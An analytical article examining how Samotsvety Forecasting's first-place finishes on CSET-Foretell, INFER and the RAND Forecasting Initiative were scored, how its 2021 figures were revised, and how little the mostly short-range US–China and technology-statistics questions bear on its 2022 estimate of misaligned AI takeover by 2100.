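# The track records of Samotsvety and similar forecasting teams, and what they say about AI risk estimates

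## Who are Samotsvety, and how are forecasters scored?

Samotsvety Forecasting is a small group of amateur forecasters who publish probabilities for future events. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland did most to start it, according to *Samotsvety Forecasting*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. They made their name on CSET-Foretell, a website that scores people's forecasts once the outcomes are known. It was later renamed INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative. As a team of three, they finished first in its 2020 and 2021 scoring seasons, each of which lasted roughly a year.

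In 2022 a larger version of the group put a 25% chance on misaligned AI takeover by 2100, meaning that AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend permanently take power from humanity. Nobody can check that probability within a year or two, so people deciding how seriously to take it look at the tournament record instead. Samotsvety's home page quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that if tournaments exist to find out whom to trust, the answer is "these guys". That inference has some gaps. The AI estimate came from a larger group than the three people who won the seasons. The platform's questions looked only three to 18 months ahead, according to CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020), while the estimate runs to 2100. How much the wins can support also depends on what the platform measured, which is less obvious than a first place suggests.

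### The group

Vanessa Pineda of Cultivate Labs, which makes the platform's software, asked the leading forecasters about their methods a few months after launch. In *The Making of a Top Forecaster*, Pineda (2020) reports that the three founders picked two questions a week, researched them separately and met on Sundays for about an hour to debate their differences. Sempere, who then ranked first, began with a base rate (how often similar things had happened before) and adjusted it for the details of the case. He revised his forecasts about once a week, often by less than five percentage points. None of the top forecasters was an expert in the subjects of the questions. Because the founders compared notes every week, their three individual placings are not independent pieces of evidence.

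When Pineda wrote about the early standings, the operators had scored only 20 questions, and she cautioned that Foretell was a long way from being able to identify "superforecasters". That title comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. The project gave it to its most accurate 1–2% of forecasters, and a successor company, Good Judgment Inc, still awards it.

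The group later grew, and Samotsvety's track-record page lists sixteen people, most of them in entries last updated in May 2023. Eight hold the superforecaster title, none of them a founder. Nine of the thirteen later members give a score from Good Judgment Open, the public forecasting site of Good Judgment Inc, and all nine beat the median score on the questions they answered. The other four have different credentials. For example, Pablo Stafforini won tournaments on other sites, and Molly Hickman did well on Foretell, where she had volunteered as an ambassador.

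The page does not explain how the later members came to join. Good Judgment Open looks like the main recruiting ground, but the forecasting world is small, and personal acquaintance probably played a part too. Two members forecast for the Swift Centre, and another has worked as an analyst for Metaculus, a rival platform. If the group chose people for their scores, the impressive list mostly reflects that selection and is little evidence of what the sixteen have done together.

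### The platform

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University launched Foretell in 2020 as a pilot to give policymakers forecasts on technology and security. In January 2022, CSET made it part of a larger programme called INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). The Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland ran INFER with Cultivate Labs, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy provided the seed money (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). RAND, a US policy research organisation, partnered with Cultivate Labs in February 2024 and relaunched the site under its own name that September (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview*, 2024). Cultivate Labs ran the software under all three names, which is the main reason to think the scoring stayed much the same.

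The RAND Forecasting Initiative has ended. Its read-only archive records 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions over seven seasons. The operators scored 298 of those questions. The archive gives no closing date, but two facts suggest that the programme ran into 2026. In October 2025 RAND and Metaculus were due to open a student tournament whose prizes included a year among RAND's Pro Forecasters, who received a monthly stipend from the platform because of their past accuracy. RAND probably would not have offered that prize if it had been planning to close the programme. One forecaster's score page also shows 2024 as the fifth season, so if seasons stayed yearly, the seventh was 2026.

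That score page also shows that the seasons differed in length. The first ran for thirteen months, from February 2020 to March 2021, the second for nine months, and later ones for a calendar year. Cultivate Labs' *Introducing Foretell Season 02* (2021) adds that a season's leaderboard counts the questions that resolved (were officially settled) during that season. A forecast made in the first season could therefore count toward the second season's scores.

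### The Brier score

Every number on those leaderboards is based on the Brier score, which a meteorologist first proposed for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened. Cultivate Labs platforms calculate this for each possible answer and add up the results. GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a yes/no question on which someone says 70% and the event happens. The forecaster gave "yes" 0.7 when the outcome was 1, and "no" 0.3 when the outcome was 0, so the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes/no questions gets 0.5.

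Many other users of the score count only one of the two squares. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses this version, in which the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the same forecast scores 0.09. Anyone comparing scores across platforms has to check which version each one uses, because the one-square version halves the score and lower scores are better.

Squaring the gap means that forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. If someone believes an event has a 70% chance, the last column below gives the average score they should expect from stating various numbers.

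| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score for someone who believes 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the lowest expected score by stating 70%, and the same holds for any other belief. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, calls such a score "strictly proper" and considers this its most important feature. The institute also complains, fairly, that squared probabilities are hard to read. One way to interpret a score is to convert it back into a probability. Yagudin's score of 0.185 on Good Judgment Open is what a person would get by putting about 70% on the correct side of every yes/no question. The median on the same questions, 0.275, corresponds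 to about 63%.

A raw Brier score doesn't account for how hard the questions were, so someone can get an excellent score by forecasting only easy ones, such as whether the sun will rise. Platforms therefore compare forecasters with others who answered the same questions.

### The relative Brier score

The platform used three names for its comparison: Accuracy Score, Net Brier Points and, later, relative Brier score. INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* both leave the arithmetic to a linked article. GJ Open spells it out, and it ran on the same software, as Sempere (2021), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, mentions in passing. There is also an outside check from the right period. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, ran tournaments on two Cultivate platforms,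 calculated the score on their own data and published the formula. It agrees with GJ Open's account. For one question, the calculation goes like this:

1. For each day on which a forecaster has a forecast standing, the software computes a Brier score. A forecast stands until its author changes it, and if someone forecasts several times in a day, only the last one counts.
2. For the same day, it computes the Brier scores of everyone with a forecast standing on that question and takes the median.
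3. It subtracts the median from the forecaster's own score, and averages the differences over the days on which the forecaster had a forecast standing.
4. It multiplies the result by the share of the question's days that the forecaster covered.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to summing (B − M) over the days the forecaster covered and dividing by T, where B is the forecaster's score on a given day, M is the median score that day, and T is the number of days the question was open. A negative result means the forecaster did better than the crowd. A day without a forecast adds nothing to the sum, so it counts as if the forecaster had matched the median.

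Schuler and colleagues give a two-day example. Two people each put 75% on the answer that turns out right, one from the first day and the other only from the second. Both have a Brier score of 0.125, and the median is 0.625 on both days. The early forecaster gets the better relative score, −0.5 against −0.25, which seems reasonable because forecasting earlier is harder. But Schuler and colleagues point out that the formula also penalizes early errors more. If two people instead put only 25% on the right answer, the early one scores +0.5 and the late one +0.25, even though the late one had more information. Schuler and colleagues wanted Cultivate Labs to replace the score with one that weights late errors more heavily and treats a missing day as the worst possible forecast. GJ Open was still using the old formula in 2023.

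The choice of the median as the benchmark also matters. On a yes/no question, a probability closer to the outcome always scores better, so the median score is in effect the score of the crowd's median probability. This is a reasonable benchmark but somewhat slow to update, because the software counts every standing forecast, however old. GJ Open displays a separate consensus line from the most recent 40% of forecasts and warns users that they can beat that line and still score worse than the median. A forecaster can also beat the median without beating the consensus. Suppose a 100-day question asks whether something will happen by a deadline. With 40 days left, it hasn't happened, the median is still 30% because many people have not returned to update, and an attentive forecaster has cut their forecast to 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the attentive forecaster scores 0.005 a day over those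 40 days against the crowd's 0.18, and finishes about 0.07 better on the question from updating alone. Weekly revision of the kind Sempere described would regularly produce such gains. Frequent updating is a useful skill, but a different one from seeing further ahead than other people.

### Season totals

Season scores are sums of the scores on individual questions. GJ Open adds up the scores within a competition and gives 0 for any question a forecaster skips, and INFER described its leaderboard figure as cumulative. Samotsvety's 2021 score of −3.259 confirms this, because neither a score on a single question nor an average of such scores can fall below −2.

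Because scores are added up, two equally accurate people can finish a season with very different totals. In the invented season below, every question has a median Brier score of 0.30.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Questions answered | Share of days covered | Season total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 10 | 100% | −1.0 |
| B | 0.20 | 30 | 100% | −3.0 |
| C | 0.20 | 30 | 50% | −1.5 |
| D | 0.10 | 10 | 100% | −2.0 |

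Forecasters A, B and C are equally accurate. B's total score is three times A's because B answered three times as many questions, and C's total is half of B's because C started forecasting halfway through each question. D is the most accurate of the four but has a lower total than B.

Real leaderboards show the same thing on a smaller scale. On a board that INFER kept for a joint project with a British government forecasting programme, the leader had −0.152 from six questions, or about −0.025 a question. The person in tenth place had −0.072 from a single question, nearly three times the leader's margin per question. The best argument for adding up scores is that one question is very little evidence, and a forecaster who beats the median on thirty questions has shown more than one who did it once. Answering more questions also hurts anyone who is worse than the crowd, so nobody reaches the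 top by activity alone. But a total mixes how good someone is with how much they did, and totals can't be compared across seasons because a different number of questions resolved each time.

### Team scores

It is less clear how teams were scored, because neither INFER nor RAND published a formula in its guidance. Both told users that team rankings updated whenever a question was scored, and that teammates could compare their team's "aggregate consensus" with the crowd forecast.

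The figures on Samotsvety's page show that the software did not simply add up members' scores, so a team could not win that way just by having more members. Hickman lists a score of −0.529 for the 2020 season, which put her eighth. The three founders finished fifth, sixth and seventh, so each must have scored −0.529 or lower, and their scores must add up to −1.587 or lower. The team's score was −0.912.

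At least three other rules fit. The software may have averaged the members' season totals, in which case the founders averaged −0.912 each. It may have averaged the scores of the members who answered each question, then added up those averages. Or it may have combined the members' forecasts into a single probability and scored that. The choice of rule affects comparisons between teams. If the software averaged season totals, a member who never forecast would count as a zero and pull the team's score towards the median, so a team of three enthusiasts would have a large advantage over a bigger, more casual one. If it averaged question by question, idle members would not affect the score, and a team would gain by having someone answer every question. A wide gap between first and second place could therefore come from better forecasts, more forecasts or having no idle members, and we cannot tell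 which from the team scores alone.

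## What did the team score on CSET-Foretell and INFER, and can it be checked?

Samotsvety reports that its team finished first in the platform's 2020 and 2021 seasons and was leading in 2022. It gives scores for 2020 and 2021 only, and the 2021 scores have changed since the group first published them. The table shows both versions, one from its current track-record page and the other from a copy it saved in a public code repository on 18 September 2022 (Samotsvety, 2022).

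| Season | Samotsvety's team | Second-best team | Pro Forecasters | Members' individual places | Forecasters ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | not given | 5th, 6th, 7th | 152 |
| 2021, as published in 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | +0.064 | 1st, 3rd, 4th | 397 |
| 2021, current version | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 | 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th | 397 |
| 2022 | "1st place", no score | not given | not given | not given | 450 |

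These are relative Brier scores, so a negative number means doing better than the crowd. The last column comes from a RAND Forecasting Initiative page that listed one user's rank in every season.

In 2020 the team did better than its members individually. All three founders were in the top 5% of the 152 people on the leaderboard, but four other people finished ahead of them. The leaderboard left out most users, since Pineda wrote in November 2020 that more than 500 forecasters had received scores. The platform probably ranked only people who had answered some minimum number of questions. If so, the 152 were the more committed users, and a high rank among them means more than a high rank among all users.

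The top rankings on that leaderboard changed a lot. In an EA Forum thread, *progress open thread november 2020* (2020), Sempere wrote that two newly settled questions had just moved him from second place to first. He scored −0.010 and −0.150 on those questions, according to his results page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative site. His total then improved from about −0.66 to −0.76 by the end of the season, but he still dropped to fifth within five months.

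### Adding up the individual scores

The platform gave every forecaster a page listing their relative Brier score on each question. A season score is the sum of these, so anyone with a copy of the pages can add up the entries and compare the totals with the rankings the group reports. The table does this for Sempere and Yagudin. Hickman's totals are those she gives in her own entry on the old and new versions of the group's page.

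| Forecaster | 2020 season | 2021 season, questions that ended by September 2022 | 2021 season, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | −0.757 | −1.244 | −1.669 |
| Yagudin | −0.587 | −1.441 | −1.527 |
| Hickman | −0.529 | −1.684 | −1.624 |

The 2020 column is consistent with the reported places. Hickman was 8th with −0.529, and the 15 scores on RAND Forecasting Initiative's page for Yagudin add up to −0.587, just enough for the 7th place he reports. Sempere describes himself as a top-five forecaster that season, so he must have been 5th. Lifland must then have been 6th, with a total between Sempere's and Yagudin's.

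Lifland's total for 2020 is less certain, but it supports the same conclusion. A RAND Forecasting Initiative page shows his 20 latest scores of the season, which add up to −0.293, but he had also answered earlier questions. Sempere scored about −0.40 on the questions that ended in that earlier period. If Lifland did about as well on those questions, his total was near −0.69, which is consistent with 6th place.

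Lifland is well ahead of the others for 2021. His latest 36 scores in two RAND Forecasting Initiative listings add up to about −2.3, while all 35 of Sempere's scores add up to −1.669. Lifland would lose first place only if he had done very badly on his remaining questions.

The individual totals for 2020 also show that the team scores were not averages of the members' season totals. The team's −0.912 is better than Sempere's −0.757, the best total among the three founders, and an average cannot be better than the best number in it. The software must have combined the members' results question by question, or merged their forecasts into one and scored that.

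So nobody can recalculate the team scores from the individual ones, which would take the formula and probably each member's daily forecasts. The individual records make a first place plausible, since three of the seven best forecasters of 2020 were on the team, but they don't show the margin.

### Why the 2021 scores changed

Between the two versions of the page, the team's 2021 score improved by 0.829. The second-best team's score got worse by 0.150, and the Pro Forecasters went from slightly worse than the crowd to better than it. The group does not explain these changes on its page, but the scores probably changed because some questions from the 2021 season took a long time to settle.

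RAND Forecasting Initiative's list of Lifland's 2021-season scores includes seven questions that ended between December 2022 and September 2023, so the platform evidently did not follow its rule that a season's leaderboard counts the questions resolved during that season. The group saved its first set of figures before any of the seven had ended. Four were about who would hold top posts in the Chinese Communist Party at the end of 2022, and the other three were about work visas, trade with China and antitrust lawsuits.

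The antitrust question took more than three years to resolve. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. government file an antitrust lawsuit* (2020), it opened in October 2020, during the first season, and stopped taking forecasts in December 2021. It resolved on 16 January 2024. Sempere and Lifland dated their latest individual rankings 3 and 4 February 2024, so the group probably updated its 2021 results around then, two years after the season officially finished.

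The late questions also explain why the members' places moved, as they should if they caused the change. Sempere answered all seven and gained 0.425 from them, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative page with his newest scores. Yagudin answered four and gained 0.086, while Hickman, by her own figures, lost 0.060. Before these questions counted, the order behind Lifland was Hickman, Yagudin, Sempere, which matches the 1st, 3rd and 4th places the group published for its founders in 2022. With the late questions included, Sempere moves up to 2nd, ahead of Hickman and Yagudin. The current page has members in 1st, 2nd, 4th and 5th place, so one outsider must have finished 3rd, with a total between Sempere's −1.669 and Hickman's −1.624.

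The group's current page describes a team of three but lists four individual places for 2021. Hickman's profile has her in 4th place, so the extra place is hers. The group seems to have added her to the list without updating the description of the team.

The same check works for the all-time ranking. As of September 2022, adding the 2020 and 2021 seasons together puts Hickman ahead of Yagudin and Sempere, and the old version of the page lists the three in that order, in 2nd, 3rd and 4th place. With the late questions included, Sempere overtakes both, and his current entry lists him 2nd. So the group copied the leaderboard's numbers correctly, at least for individuals.

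The size of the change in the team's own score is harder to confirm. Lifland gained the most from the late questions, 0.527, and the three founders together gained 1.038. If the software averaged the members' scores on each question and then added up the averages, the team would have gained about 0.51. Merging the forecasts would probably have given more, because a merged forecast usually scores better than the individual forecasts do on average, so a gain of 0.829 is believable. Hickman may also have joined the team, or the group may have taken its first figures from the leaderboard some months before September 2022, in which case more than seven questions separate the two versions.

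The revised scores are the better ones to use because they include questions that the first version missed. The team stayed in first place, but its lead over the second-best team grew from the 1.391 that people were quoting to 2.370, so about two-fifths of the final lead came after the group had already published a result for the season. The group never names the second-best team, so it may not be the same team in both versions. Readers in 2022 saw "1st place in 2021" next to a precise score, with no hint that the score was provisional.

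### "Twice as good as the next-best team"

The most quoted description of the team's win comes from the provisional scores. On the old version of its track-record page, Samotsvety captioned a screenshot of the 2021 leaderboard by saying the team was "a bit more than twice as good" as the runner-up, judged by relative Brier score. This is based on dividing 2.43 by 1.039, which gives about 2.3.

Scott Alexander passed the comparison on to a much larger audience. In the passage reproduced in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, he wrote that the team had won "by an absolutely obscene margin" and quoted the phrase "around twice as good as the next-best team". The quoted wording differs slightly from the caption, so he may have been quoting another text by the group. Samotsvety's home page quotes his passage, so visitors read a well-known outsider's verdict on the team. However, the number behind that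 verdict is the group's own calculation, and Alexander's passage adds no separate check of it.

Later descriptions went further. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called Samotsvety "the world's top forecasting team" and said that Lifland had won the top forecasting competition. Samotsvety had finished first on one platform, which ranked a few hundred people a year. Patel added that the team was top by technical measures used among superforecasters, but the platform's leaderboards did not compare it with forecasters who competed only elsewhere.

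The bigger trouble with "twice as good" is the arithmetic. Dividing one relative Brier score by another does not show how many times more accurate the first team was. Here is the same division for each set of scores:

| Season | Division | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.912 ÷ 0.062 | 14.7 |
| 2021, as published in 2022 | 2.43 ÷ 1.039 | 2.3 |
| 2021, current version | 3.259 ÷ 0.889 | 3.7 |

The team's relative score was fifteen times its nearest rival's in 2020 and two or four times a year later, but these ratios don't show how many times better the team was. The 2020 ratio is so high because the second-best team barely beat the crowd. A relative score of zero means being as accurate as the median forecaster, not having no accuracy, so dividing by a rival's score close to zero produces a very large ratio. Dividing by the Pro Forecasters' first reported 2021 score of +0.064 gives a meaningless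 ratio of minus 38.

An invented example shows how much the ratio depends on the crowd. Teams A and B answer the same 30 questions and get average Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.25. A team would get roughly those scores by putting 68% and 65%, respectively, on the correct side of every yes/no question. Only the crowd's score changes from row to row.

| Crowd's median Brier score | A's season total | B's season total | A ÷ B | A's lead over B |
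|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −3.0 | −1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.26 | −1.8 | −0.3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.24 | −1.2 | +0.3 | −4 | 1.5 |

Both teams make the same forecasts in all three rows. A goes from "twice as good" in the first row to "six times as good" in the second only because the crowd got better. A's lead stays at 1.5 in every row, because subtracting one team's total from the other's removes the crowd's score.

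There is a mathematical argument for comparing forecasters by the lead, meaning the difference between their scores, rather than by the ratio. Aldous, a statistician at Berkeley, splits a forecaster's expected score into two parts. If the event's true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first part is the event's unavoidable uncertainty, which is the same for everyone, and the second is the forecaster's own error. When two people answer the same questions, subtracting their scores cancels the first part, but dividing them does not. So over many questions the difference estimates relative ability, while the ratio also depends on how hard the questions were.

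By that measure the team's lead was 0.850 in 2020 and 2.370 in 2021, so the season with the most striking ratio had the smaller lead. Aldous's argument assumes that both sides answer the same questions, but teams on the platform could choose theirs, and a team that answered more questions had more chances to build up a lead. More questions also counted in 2021 than in 2020, at least for the founders. Sempere had 18 scores in the first season and 35 in the second, and Yagudin had 15 and then 45. Some of the growth in the lead is due to this increase in questions.

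The team can defensibly claim that it finished 2.370 points ahead of the next team in 2021, on a scale where the crowd's median forecaster scores zero. To its credit, the group has dropped the "twice as good" caption from the current page and hasn't replaced it with the ratio of 3.7 that its new figures would give. Alexander's version of the claim is still on the home page.

### Who can confirm the record

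Samotsvety linked to leaderboards that visitors could see only after signing in, which is no longer possible, so checking its scores now depends on the platform's read-only archive. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the archive preserves the scored questions, the all-time standings and one leaderboard per season, as they stood when the platform closed. Forecasters appear under their usernames, which were elifland, Loki and yagudin for the founders and mollygh for Hickman. The archive's description doesn't mention team standings, which Samotsvety is famous for.

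The claims therefore differ in how well an outsider can check them:

| Claim | Best available confirmation |
|---|---|
| Members' places in each season and of all time | The archived leaderboards |
| Sempere's and Yagudin's season totals | Saved copies of the platform's score pages, which anyone can add up |
| The three founders formed one team | Pineda's 2020 post on the platform's own blog |
| The team's 2021 result | A screenshot that the group posted, taken from a page that required signing in |
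| The team's 2020 score and its lead over the second-best team | The group's word |
| First place in 2022 | The group's word, written before the season ended |

A screenshot from the group is better evidence than an unsupported statement, but the group still chose what to capture and when, and the caption in the old version matches the provisional scores. The revised 2021 figures therefore depend more on the group's word than a reader might assume from the table. The timing of the revision supports them, since the scores changed when the late questions should have changed them.

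Outside praise is weaker evidence than it seems. The *Media mentions* page quotes a Vox article saying that the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history all belonged to Samotsvety, and that the gap between them and fifth place was larger than the gap between fifth and tenth. This claim can be checked against the archived all-time standings, but it concerns individuals' totals, which grow with the number of questions they answer. In the same article, Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, praised the group for "their impressive accuracy" and for scoring its own forecasts. His opinion carries some weight because RAND went on to run the platform, but he did not confirm any particular score.

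The best reason to believe the team results is that they were easy to check for several years. Other users, including members of the teams Samotsvety says it beat, could sign in and see the team leaderboards, so inventing scores would have been a foolish risk. The individual records also match the places Samotsvety reports, including the changes caused by the late questions. The team very likely came first in both 2020 and 2021. The exact margins are probably right too, but an outsider starting today would have to trust the group for them.

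The page contains some mistakes and outdated entries. Lifland's profile lists him as the best individual forecaster in "seasons one and two" as of February 2024, but the team achievements on the same page put the three founders 5th, 6th and 7th in 2020. These can't both be true of the same leaderboard. His scores fit 6th place much better, and to finish first he would have needed a far better start to the season than Sempere had. He may have been counting from the 2021 season, since the platform took the name INFER only in January 2022, or the entry may be wrong. The archived 2020 leaderboard can settle it. Yagudin's profile still lists him in 3rd place for 2021, which was right in 2022, but his total of −1.527 now puts him 5th. He is the only founder who lost places in the revision.

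The claim about 2022 is the weakest. The group had written "We still hold 1st place in 2022" by 18 September 2022, more than three months before that season ended, and has not changed the sentence since. The sentence gives no score. The group also says its founders were forecasting much less by then. Lifland's newest results, on a RAND Forecasting Initiative page that covers all seasons, include only four questions from outside the 2021 season, which total +0.064, slightly worse than the crowd. Sempere's newest results include none.

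The team may have led the 2022 season, in which two of its three founders did little, because some questions from the 2021 season counted twice. Another forecaster's page from the RAND Forecasting Initiative seems to list some of the same questions under both years. If 2021 questions that ended during 2022 counted again, the founders would have started with scores high enough to put a team near the top with hardly any new forecasts. By September 2022, Lifland had scored about −1.8 on those questions, Yagudin −1.26 and Sempere −1.12. The first place in 2022 would then mostly repeat the 2021 result and add little to the evidence from the first two seasons.

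## What kinds of question were they scored on?

The platform's operators mostly asked about US–China relations and existing statistics, such as how much money American startups raise or how many work visas big technology companies get. The three founders' score pages list 80 questions in total. Fourteen mention AI, machine learning or facial recognition, but none is about what an AI system can do or what harm one might cause.

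The 80 questions are most, but not all, of those the founders answered. Sempere's record is complete, with 53 scores on three RAND Forecasting Initiative pages. The saved pages have 56 scores for Lifland and 40 for Yagudin. Lifland's RAND Forecasting Initiative list for 2021 filled three pages of up to twenty scores each, which means at least 41 scores. The sample has 36 of them, so at least five are missing, from questions that ended around the start of 2022 or earlier. His 2020 scores for questions that ended before October are also missing. Yagudin's record lacks his earliest scores and about twenty from between October 2021 and January 2022. The sample has none of Hickman's individual scores.

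The sample therefore cannot show how Lifland's or Yagudin's whole 2021 total breaks down, or which questions the founders looked at but skipped. INFER let people skip any question they felt unable to make an informed judgment on.

### Subjects

The table sorts the 80 questions by subject and gives the founders' relative Brier scores on one example from each. A negative score means they did better than the crowd. For some rolling questions, such as whether China would attack Vietnam, India or Taiwan "in the next six months", the operators scored each period separately, and the table counts each period separately too.

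| Subject | Questions | Example | Lifland | Sempere | Yagudin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies: jobs, revenue, funding and similar figures | 14 | US job postings that require machine learning, second half of 2021 | −0.207 | −0.165 | −0.131 |
| Technology companies: lawsuits, takeovers and other events | 6 | Microsoft agrees to buy TikTok's US service by September 2020 | – | −0.302 | – |
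| China: trade, party politics, foreign relations | 18 | Chinese chipmakers under new US export controls in 2021 | −0.291 | −0.230 | – |
| Military incidents | 18 | Chinese forces fire on a foreign vessel by September 2020 | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| AI research, spending and media coverage | 11 | AI papers on a preprint site, second half of 2021 | +0.072 | −0.095 | −0.090 |
| Visas | 5 | Chinese share of O-1 visas, summer 2020 | +0.223 | −0.047 | – |
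| Other | 8 | World Health Organization declares a new emergency by July 2022 | −0.046 | +0.098 | −0.018 |

The mix of questions reflects the platform's purpose. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explain in *Future Indices* that CSET wanted forecasts of trends that it could link to policy-relevant scenarios. Many question pages name their scenario, such as "An Isolated China in a Globalized World". A trend is only useful for this if someone can look up its value on a fixed date. That was possible for visa approvals, but mostly not for the abilities of AI systems.

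More than a fifth of the questions on the list are about military incidents, but they contributed almost nothing to the scores. Apart from the question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine, the founders' 23 scores on military questions all lie within 0.016 of zero and add up to −0.063. Lifland gained almost seven times as much from a single question about a Chinese politician.

Under the Brier score, someone who judges rare disasters very well and someone who merely agrees that they are unlikely get nearly the same score until a disaster happens. For example, the crowd's final forecast that Chinese forces would fire on another country's vessel in the first half of 2021 was 11%, according to CSET-Foretell's *csetforetell questions*, a list that Sempere saved in his public code repository. If the median had stood at 11% throughout and no such incident had happened, a person who said 0% from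 the first day would have gained 2 × 0.11² = 0.024 on the median, the most anyone could have gained. These 23 scores are therefore weak evidence about the founders' judgment of catastrophes.

### AI questions

The 14 questions that touch on AI are the 11 in the AI row of the table, two on machine learning job postings and one on funding for facial recognition companies. In these, the operators asked about quantities, such as how many AI papers researchers would post, what share would have a Chinese co-author, and how much the US Department of Defense would spend on AI research contracts.

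On some of these questions, the crowd was so accurate that individual forecasters had almost no room to do better. Its mean forecast for the number of AI papers on the preprint site in the third quarter of 2020 was 10,793, and the correct answer was 10,808, according to CSET-Foretell. Lifland beat the median on that question by 0.021.

In the two questions closest to AI's harms, forecasters predicted what share of US news articles on AI would be about privacy and security, and what share of corporate press releases on AI would mention AI ethics. The operators settled both by searching text for words such as "privacy" and "bias". Lifland gained 0.205 on the news question, but doing well on it takes familiarity with a news database rather than a view on whether AI is dangerous. According to the question page, the previous result, 1.3% over two months of summer 2020, was unrepresentative, since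 the figure for the second half of that year was 0.7%.

The founders beat the crowd on the AI questions. They have 28 scores on the fourteen questions, of which 23 are better than the median and five, all Lifland's, are worse. Lifland's scores still add up to −0.673, but all of that comes from three questions, on funding for facial recognition companies, machine learning job postings, and the news articles. His other eleven scores add up to slightly worse than zero.

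The platform later kept a separate leaderboard for AI. The version in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence*, from about October 2024, lists twenty people, and none of the founders is among them. I wouldn't count their absence against them.

Sixteen of the twenty people on the leaderboard were ranked on one or two questions. Lifland's score of −0.673 would have put him fifth, so the leaderboard evidently counted different questions, probably newer ones.

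### Form and horizon

Of the 80 questions, 38 were yes/no. The other 42 were about a number, a share or a date, and forecasters split 100% probability across a few ranges, usually five. For example, the ranges for US trade in goods with China in 2021 went from under $400 billion to over $640 billion in steps of $80 billion.

The operators often reissued numerical questions with new dates, which helped anyone who checked how the previous version had turned out. The crowd's mean forecast for US–China trade in 2020 was $506 billion, and the true figure was $560.1 billion. When the operators opened the question for 2022, the crowd's mean for 2021 was still only $524 billion, well below the 2020 total. Lifland gained 0.268 on the 2021 question and Sempere gained 0.140, probably by expecting more trade than the crowd did. There was a similar opportunity on visas. The crowd's mean forecast was that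 Chinese nationals would get 4.3% of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability, their assistants and families) in the 2021 fiscal year, although they had received 1.1% in its first four months. Sempere gained 0.152 on that question.

Most of the questions were about the near future. Sempere's saved lists, from about March 2021, include 29 of the 80 questions. Twenty of these covered periods ending in 2021, and eight covered periods ending in 2022. The other, on whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook, ran to January 2025. One of the shortest-term questions was what GameStop's opening share price would be on a particular Tuesday.

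Within this range, the founders' advantage did not shrink as the horizon grew. On the eight questions that ran into 2022, Lifland averaged −0.120 and Sempere −0.080, compared with −0.065 and −0.048 over all their known 2021-season scores. But eight questions are a small sample, and four of them were about the same Communist Party congress. On the antitrust question, the only one with a horizon of several years, Yagudin gained 0.109, Lifland gained 0.019 and Sempere lost 0.027.

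### How few questions carry the margin

Lifland's newest twenty scores in the 2021 season add up to −1.431. The table shows where that total comes from.

| Question | Lifland's score |
|---|---|
| Chen Min'er on China's Politburo Standing Committee at the end of 2022 | −0.426 |
| US trade with China in 2021 | −0.268 |
| Share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China, 2022 | −0.263 |
| Hu Chunhua on the Politburo Standing Committee at the end of 2022 | −0.195 |
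| NVIDIA acquires the chip designer Arm by March 2022 | −0.188 |
| Russia invades Ukraine by the end of 2022 | −0.130 |
| The other fourteen questions together | +0.039 |
| **Total** | **−1.431** |

The top four questions supply −1.151, or 80% of the total. That share is high partly because the total subtracts Lifland's losses from his gains. His thirteen gains alone add up to 1.738, and the same four questions make up two-thirds of that. But on the fourteen questions outside the top six, he did no better overall than the median forecaster, beating the crowd on seven and losing to it on seven.

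Large gains are possible only where the crowd is badly wrong. When the question on Chen opened in March 2021, the first ten forecasters gave him a median 84% chance of a seat on the committee, the party's top leadership group. He didn't get one, so that median would score 1.41, which leaves a lot of room to do better. By contrast, 295 people forecast whether Xi Jinping would still be General Secretary, compared with an average of 61 on older questions. The crowd's final forecast in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Xi Jinping be General Secretary* was 98.59%, and the founders' scores on it were all within 0.014 of zero.

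The crowd's forecasts on the committee seats eventually became accurate. Its forecast for Li Keqiang, the premier at the time, began at 62% and ended at 1% in the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive, and he also lost his seat. Lifland therefore probably earned most of his gain on Chen in the months before the party announced the committee in October 2022. The Chen question drew 622 forecasts from 84 people over more than 21 months, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Chen Min'er be a member of the Standing Committee* (2021), so Lifland was compared with a sizable group.

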